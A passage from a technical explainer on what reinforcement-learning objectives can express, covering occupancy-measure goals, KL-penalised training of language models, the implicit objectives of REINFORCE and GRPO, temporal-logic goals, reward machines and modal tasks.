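Lin and colleagues call the slope at a policy's own occupancy measure a "pseudo-reward". Expressing a goal is trivial if the reward can depend on the policy. If each policy receives (1 − γ) times its score at every step, its start value equals its score, whatever the scores are. Policy-dependent rewards rule out even less than history-dependent ones, which must respect expected utility. The slope is more useful than that constant reward because the agent can use it to improve, but computing it requires specifying f first. It therefore seems that f expresses the goal and the changing reward is a way of pursuing it.

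These problems can also be read in a way that keeps the reward function fixed. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) connects them to mean-field games, in which each member of a large population receives a reward that depends on how the whole population spreads its visits. When the objective is entropy, the less crowded action gives a higher reward, so nobody gains by switching when half the population takes each action. The even mix is therefore an equilibrium for the population, which is a weaker property than being the only optimal policy for one agent.

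According to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, methods that improve a policy in small steps still work for goals about how a policy spreads its visits, because they use only the objective's slope at the current policy. Q-learning doesn't work directly, because it solves the Bellman optimality equation for a reward that is only correct near the current policy. In the one-state example, it would jump from shares of 0.9 and 0.1 to always taking the second action, which would lose all the entropy.

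Recent work suggests that the curvature otherwise adds little difficulty. For large environments whose transitions have a known low-dimensional structure, Lin and colleagues get within ε of the best score, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, with a number of trajectories that grows as 1/ε², as it does for ordinary rewards. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient methods can find an equilibrium between two competing agents with such scores, even though the scores satisfy no Bellman equation. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that f itself is wrong by training a policy against the worst f in a given set.

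### The average of many runs and a single run

The score f(ρ) applies to visits averaged over all possible runs. Someone who will see only one run, such as a patient who goes through a treatment once, may care about the score of that run instead. For an ordinary reward, the two scores agree on average, but for a curved f they can differ a great deal.

In the two-state example, suppose an agent chooses one policy for each run, "always stay" with probability 4/9 and "move from A, stay in B" with probability 5/9. Averaged over runs, it spends half its time in each state, which gives the maximum entropy of 0.693. But each run spends most or all of its time in one state. The first policy has an entropy of 0 and the second 0.325, so the average entropy of a run is only 0.18. "Always move" has an entropy of 0.692 in every run.

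A policy with memory can score slightly higher still. At γ = 0.9, an agent can follow a fixed sequence of stays and moves that spends exactly half its discounted time in A, which scores 0.693 in every run. No stationary policy can do this, because deterministic ones miss the even split and random ones produce different splits in different runs.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) study this gap for runs of fixed length in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. In one test, an agent has six steps to cover three states. The best policy for a single run is deterministic, uses the history of visited states and covers the states evenly every time. The policy that maximises the entropy of the state visits averaged over runs randomises in all three states, so some of its runs are uneven. They found the same pattern when an agent had to match a demonstrator who spent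 a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. Their bound on the loss from optimising the wrong version of the objective shrinks as 1/√n when the score covers n runs together, so the problem is worst when only one run counts, as for a robot that trains in simulation and then performs once.

State augmentation turns the single-run version into an ordinary MDP, with f as the reward at the end of the run. A table of visit counts is enough memory because f ignores the order of visits. With three states and twenty steps, there are only 231 possible final tables, but this number grows very quickly with the number of states. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard.

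*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the gap often persists in endless runs, where Mutti and colleagues had suggested it would fade. In the paper's example, the agent moves from a starting state to one of two others and stays there for ever, and the aim is to minimise the sum of the squared shares. If γ = 0.9 and the agent chooses between the two states with a fair coin, the average shares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, which score 0.415. Each single run has shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, which score 0.82. Averaging the shares over K runs before scoring them divides the expected gap of 0.405 by K. If long-run averages replace discounted shares, the gap disappears when each policy eventually settles into a single pattern of visits wherever it starts. It can remain when a run can get stuck in one of several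 parts of the environment, as it does here.

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually begin with a model that already writes well, and many subtract a penalty for departing from it. For a single question, with each complete answer y as one action, the score is

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy reweights the reference:

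π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the score. It becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is largest when π = π\*.

Suppose the reference model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimal model is then correct 40 per cent of the time at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1. If one correct answer was three times as likely as another under the reference, it stays three times as likely. An answer with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. Without the penalty, any division of probability among the correct answers would be optimal. The penalty breaks these ties, and as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct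 answers.

When the model writes one token at a time, the same formula holds in each state, with Q(s, a) in place of R(y). Here Q counts the expected later rewards minus the later penalties. The optimum gives every token that the reference might write a positive probability, so no Markov reward without a penalty can make it the only optimal policy. Unlike the entropy of visits, though, this score keeps a Bellman equation:

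V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over a.

It still holds because the penalty in a state depends only on the action probabilities in that state. A visit's contribution to the entropy of visits, however, depends on how often the agent reaches the state across all routes.

If the reference policy picks all actions equally often, the penalty is Cao and colleagues' entropy bonus, apart from a constant. Bagatella and colleagues prove that rewards with this bonus can produce policies that score arbitrarily close to the best for any differentiable f. Cao and colleagues' formula makes this plausible, because one can take the best policy for f, give every action at least a tiny probability, and compute the reward that makes the resulting policy optimal. But this requires already knowing the best policy for f. Bagatella and colleagues instead train a model on a family of rewards in advance,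 then search the resulting policies once f is given.

### What training on right and wrong answers maximises

Even without a penalty, the usual training algorithms may not maximise the average reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider algorithms that sample several answers to each question, mark them right or wrong, and adjust the model to make the right ones more likely. If p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly, each algorithm performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over questions, for some increasing function h.

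REINFORCE, the oldest of them, gives each correct answer the same weight, and its h is p itself. Rejection sampling averages over the correct answers only, which divides the update by roughly p. Since the slope of log p is 1/p, its h is close to the logarithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, as *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets out. For right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), and 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the slope of 2 arcsin √p. The slope shows how strongly each algorithm pulls on a question:

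| Algorithm | h(p) | Pull at p = 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | about 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |

These functions are accurate only for large groups. At p = 0.01, the formula for GRPO gives a pull of 10, but Davis and Recht's exact expression gives 2.6 with eight answers per question. The pull is smaller because 92 per cent of groups contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them. Davis and Recht also leave out two parts of the standard GRPO objective, the KL penalty and a limit on how far each update can go.

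The choice of h does not matter for a single question, since every increasing function ranks the policies in the same way. It also does not matter for many questions if the model can learn to answer all of them perfectly. Otherwise the best policy depends on h. Suppose a model can reach success rates of 90 and 10 per cent on two questions, or 45 per cent on both. The first option scores higher under REINFORCE and GRPO, and the second scores higher under the logarithm. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, and they compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing about which loss function is best for classification.

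The choice of objective may matter more for variety. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) checks whether p h′(p) rises with p to test whether an objective makes likely answers ever more likely at the expense of others. p h′(p) rises for plain p and for GRPO's function, and is constant for the logarithm. For pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, it rises only until p reaches 1/k and then falls. With eight attempts, pass@k therefore stops favouring likelier answers once the success rate passes 12.5 per cent.

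## Can a reward express goals about the whole history or about what remains possible?

An occupancy measure counts an agent's visits to each state but doesn't record their order. Some goals, such as "pick up the key before going to the door", depend on that order. Others, such as "never leave the building", depend on the whole run. Goals such as "always be able to return to the start" depend on what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

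### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing infinite sequences of events. Computer scientists first used it in the 1970s to specify how a system should behave, so that they could verify that it did. It adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, take the first two of these examples from standard test problems:

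- "Always up" is true if a pole balanced on a moving cart never falls.
- "Eventually goal" is true if a car gets to the top of a hill at some point.
- "Not door, until key" is true if the agent gets the key at some point and doesn't go to the door before then.

The operators can be combined. "Always eventually b" is true if b happens infinitely often, because at every moment another b is still to come.

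A formula is either true or false of a whole run, so it is natural to rank policies by the probability that a run satisfies it. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a key room on one side and a door on the other, and from the key room it can only go back to the hall. The goal is to reach the door, but only after getting the key. A robot with memory gets the key, returns to the hall and goes to the door, so it succeeds with probability 1.

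A stationary policy uses the same probabilities every time the robot is in the hall. If the robot picks the key room with probability x < 1, it eventually reaches the door, and it succeeds if its first trip was to the key room. Its chance of success is therefore x. But at x = 1 the robot never goes to the door, and the chance drops to 0. So no stationary policy is best, even though the environment is finite and the robot always knows where it is.

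### Reward machines

The robot only needs to remember whether it has the key, and a reward machine can supply that memory. In the definition used by Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, the machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule for changing state after each step, and a separate reward function for each state. This one is enough for the robot:

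| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key (start) | Robot enters the key room | Has key | 0 |
| No key | Robot reaches the door | Failed | 0 |
| Has key | Robot reaches the door | Done | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. With three places and four machine states, there are at most 12 combined states, and the reward is Markov on these states. At γ = 0.9, for a robot in the hall without the key, going to the key room is worth 0.81, because the reward comes two steps later, and going to the door is worth 0. Once it has the key, going to the door is worth 1 and going back to the key room is worth 0.81. The best policy is stationary on the combined states, although it takes different actions in the hall at different times.

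### Speed against certainty

The machine solves the memory problem, but discounting can still change which path ranks higher. Suppose the agent can take one of two paths to a goal, and the machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches it. The short path takes one step but works only with probability 0.9, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The long path takes 20 steps and always works. "Eventually goal" ranks the long path higher, but at γ = 0.9 the short path has the higher value, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 compared with 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

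The long path has the higher value only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ, so γ must exceed about 0.9945. If the long path took 200 steps, γ would have to exceed about 0.9995. Every discount factor below 1 ranks the paths in the wrong order in some environment.

Choosing the rewards more cleverly doesn't help. Alur and colleagues prove this with an agent that chooses once between trying for the goal directly and entering a waiting room. Suppose first that the direct attempt always works and the waiting room has no exit. Any suitable reward must then give the direct attempt a higher value, by some margin. Now suppose the direct attempt has a tiny probability of failing, and an agent in the waiting room has a tiny probability of moving to the goal at each step. Discounted values barely change, so the direct attempt still has the higher value. But waiting is now the better choice, because it eventually leads to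 the goal with probability 1.

The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history, so adding memory to the state doesn't avoid the result. But it applies only when a single reward must work for all transition probabilities. A designer who knows these probabilities can find the best policy and then write a reward that makes it optimal.

Dropping the discount is a simpler remedy for some formulas. *Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) analyses programs that make random choices and adds "ghost variables", which record parts of the history without affecting what the program does. One such variable lets the program collect a reward of 1 on its first visit to a chosen set of states and nothing on later visits. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of ever visiting the set.

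### Translating into average reward

Average reward works for these formulas too. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step afterwards. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average is the probability of reaching it. For a goal of the form "always safe", the machine gives 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on.

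"Always eventually b" is harder to express as a reward. If a machine gives 1 whenever b happens, a policy that has b at every step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never, averages 0.9 per step. A policy that is certain to have b once every hundred steps averages only 0.01, even though it is certain to satisfy the formula. Giving 1 at every step within a hundred steps of the last b fixes this case, but a policy that has b once every 10,000 steps still averages only about 0.01. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine that responds only to whether b holds fails in some environment, because with limited memory it can't distinguish a very long gap from a permanent one.

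They left open whether the designer could succeed by tailoring the machine to the environment's states and actions, without knowing the transition probabilities. Xuan-Bach Le and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can be done for every LTL formula.

An alternative is to change the environment slightly. In one method that Alur and colleagues describe, every occurrence of b gives the agent a small probability 1 − λ of moving to a special final state, and the agent maximises its chance of ending there. That chance is 1 if b happens infinitely often and 1 − λᵏ if b happens k times. For other formulas, the designer first builds an automaton that visits certain "accepting" states infinitely often exactly when the formula is true, and visits to these states take the place of b.

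The method works once λ is high enough, but how high depends on the environment. At λ = 0.99, a policy that produces b a hundred times and then stops scores 0.63, which beats a policy that produces b for ever with probability 0.6 and otherwise never produces it. At λ = 0.999, the first policy scores only 0.10, so the second correctly ranks higher. A related method, which uses a lower discount factor in accepting states and a higher one elsewhere, has the same drawback. In both cases the designer needs the transition probabilities to be sure that the parameter is high enough.

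### How much experience is enough?

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities faces a further difficulty. Yang and colleagues consider two environments in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability p, and action 2 leads to a trap with the same probability. Either action otherwise leaves the agent where it is. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. However small p is, an agent that always takes the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and one that always takes the wrong action never does.

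Until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. To find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps of experience. For 90 per cent confidence this is about 1,600 steps when p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no fixed number of steps is always enough.

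With discounting, the same mistake loses little value. If the first step in the goal gives a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001 the right action is worth 0.009 and the wrong one 0. This small loss helps to explain why discounted rewards allow guarantees that "eventually" goals don't.

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an LTL goal with a guarantee of this kind if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" meets this condition, while "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" don't. They also ran existing algorithms on the two-action example with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the experience needed for 90 per cent reliability rose steeply as p fell. The theorem doesn't rule out learning in the limit of unlimited experience. A designer can recover a guarantee by setting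 a deadline, or by knowing in advance that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, one in a thousand.

Small errors in a model of the environment cause a similar problem. An agent that always stays put satisfies "always safe" with probability 1 if staying put is safe, but with probability 0 if each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. Alur and colleagues point out that discounted values don't jump like this, and they use the jump to prove that no learning algorithm has a general guarantee for "always safe" goals.

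### What the agent could do

LTL describes only what happens in a run. The requirement "You should always be able to return to the start" concerns what the agent could do, so an agent can satisfy it without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, the philosophers' term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They formalise these tasks with a reward R(s, a, P) that may depend on the transition probabilities P as well as on the state and action. For example, the agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start.

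Skalse and Abate's theorem about modal tasks has two parts. The first is that in any one environment, some ordinary reward produces the same policy ordering as the modal reward. This follows immediately, because the transition function P is fixed and the designer can substitute it into the formula. The second is that no ordinary reward produces the same ordering as the modal reward in every environment, unless the modal task is "vacuous". This part is true by definition, because they call a task vacuous when some ordinary reward does produce its ordering in every environment. It becomes informative only with a proof that some natural task isn't vacuous.

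No single ordinary reward can express the goal "always be able to return" in every environment. Suppose an agent starts in a hall and chooses a left or a right room. In either room it can work, which keeps it there, or try to go back. In one environment, going back succeeds from the left room and fails from the right, and in a second environment the reverse is true. Consider the policies "go left and always work" and "go right and always work". Neither ever tries to go back, so each produces the same run in both environments. An ordinary reward must therefore give each policy the same value in both environments, and so rank the two policies the same way. But under this goal, the left policy is better in the first environment and the right policy is better in the second. The same argument rules out history-dependent rewards and LTL formulas, which also evaluate only the run.

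Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limit. To write an ordinary reward for the task, the designer would have to list all the states from which the start is reachable, but reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent pursue a task in an environment nobody has mapped. This is a good objection when the environment is unknown. A designer who has a model can compute the list by tracing transitions backwards from the start, which is easy even for large finite environments. If there are only a few candidate environments, the designer can also add a label to the state that identifies which one the agent is in. In the example with two rooms, one extra bit makes the reward ordinary again, although the agent may have to discover the bit's value. So the limit applies to rewards that the designer has to fix before anyone knows what the agent will be able to do.

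Modal goals can be useful when an agent trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where accidents may be more likely than the simulator suggested. Skalse and Abate argue that "never enter a state from which you could quickly reach an unsafe one" would be more robust than "never enter an unsafe state", because it leaves a margin for such errors. Research on avoiding side effects often relies on similar ideas about which options an agent keeps open.

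The paper also sketches a learning method but doesn't implement or test it. Besides learning its main task, the agent learns the optimal value function of an auxiliary task, such as getting back to the start. The reward for the main task can then depend on these auxiliary values, and the agent uses its current estimates of them while it learns. It needs an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn the best way back while the agent is doing something else.

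To express "always be able to return", they multiply the ordinary reward by a number that is 0 where return is impossible and rises towards 1 as the auxiliary value grows. If the ordinary rewards are negative, such as −1 per step, multiplying by 0 removes them, so the agent gains by going somewhere it can't come back from. Their formula for staying away from unsafe states avoids this problem by subtracting a penalty instead. Its auxiliary task gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the formula subtracts the auxiliary value of each state the agent enters. The penalty is 1 if the agent could reach an unsafe state in one step and 0.49 if it would need three.

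### Seventeen ways to state an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective, including Markov rewards, reward machines, linear temporal logic (LTL), average reward, several kinds of multi-objective rule and direct rankings of policies. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of stationary policies that the other can. The paper determines whether the first formalism can express the second for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

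A single ordering of policies in a single environment is enough to show that one formalism can't express another. One proof uses the two-state example with A and B. The agent starts in A, moves to B with probability α at each step, and then stays there. Under "never enter B", the policy with α = 0 scores 1. Every other policy eventually enters B, so it scores 0, even if α is one in a million.

No reward machine with a fixed discount factor can produce this ordering, because its start value changes continuously with α. For example, with a reward of −1 for every step in B and γ = 0.9, the value is −9 at α = 1, −0.83 at α = 0.01 and −0.09 at α = 0.001. If all the policies with α above 0 had the same value, then by continuity the policy with α = 0 would have it too. Average reward can produce the ordering with a reward of 1 for every step in A, because a slight change in the policy can make the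 average jump.

Other pairs come apart for different reasons:

| Formalism | An ordering it can't produce | One that can |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Using each action in exactly one state is better than repeating one action | Reward machine |
| Reward machine | Never entering B is better than entering it eventually, and all policies that enter it are equally bad | LTL |
| Average reward | One of two routes to the same final state is better | Markov reward |
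| LTL | Three policies are in strict order in an environment without chance | Markov reward |
| Expected value of any function of the run | A 50 per cent chance of some event is good enough, and a higher chance is no better | Function of the start value |

The LTL row holds because a formula is either true or false. Without chance, each deterministic policy produces one run, which scores 1 or 0, so only two scores are possible. In the last row, an expected value that rises with the chance of the event up to 50 per cent has to keep rising beyond that, whereas a function of the start value can stop rising.

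The second row depends on the fixed discount factor. Without discounting, a machine can give −1 at the first entry to B and 0 at all other times. The policy that never enters B then has an expected total of 0 and all the others have −1, which is the required ordering. The 17 formalisms don't include undiscounted totals or discounts that vary with the transition.

Some of the equivalences that Subramani and colleagues prove are also less useful than they sound. They show, for example, that applying an arbitrary function to the return of a Markov reward is as expressive as applying one to the whole run. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, and γ = 0.1. The decimal digits of the return then record every action the agent took, so a function of the return can recover the run and score it in any way. The paper acknowledges that computers store only a limited number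 of digits, and the function may also be very irregular. Similarly, rules that combine several start values can match any function of the occupancy measure, but the proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With ten states and two actions, this requires 200 rewards.

The comparison covers only stationary policies. Its negative results carry over to policies with memory, but some of its positive results don't. For stationary policies, rankings of occupancy measures can reproduce anything a reward machine can. But in the earlier environment where the agent alternates between two states, an agent that tosses a coin at every step has the same occupancy measure as one that tosses once and then uses each action in exactly one state. Any ranking of occupancy measures must therefore rank these two agents equally, but a reward machine can separate them by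 rewarding changes of action.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is "both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise" with current techniques. Their theorems establish the gaps in what each formalism can express, but their claim about optimisation is a judgement. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and they leave a study of the trade-off to later work. Yang and colleagues' theorem provides some evidence for this view. It rules out general learning guarantees for any LTL goal without a deadline, and LTL is far from the most expressive of the 17 formalisms.
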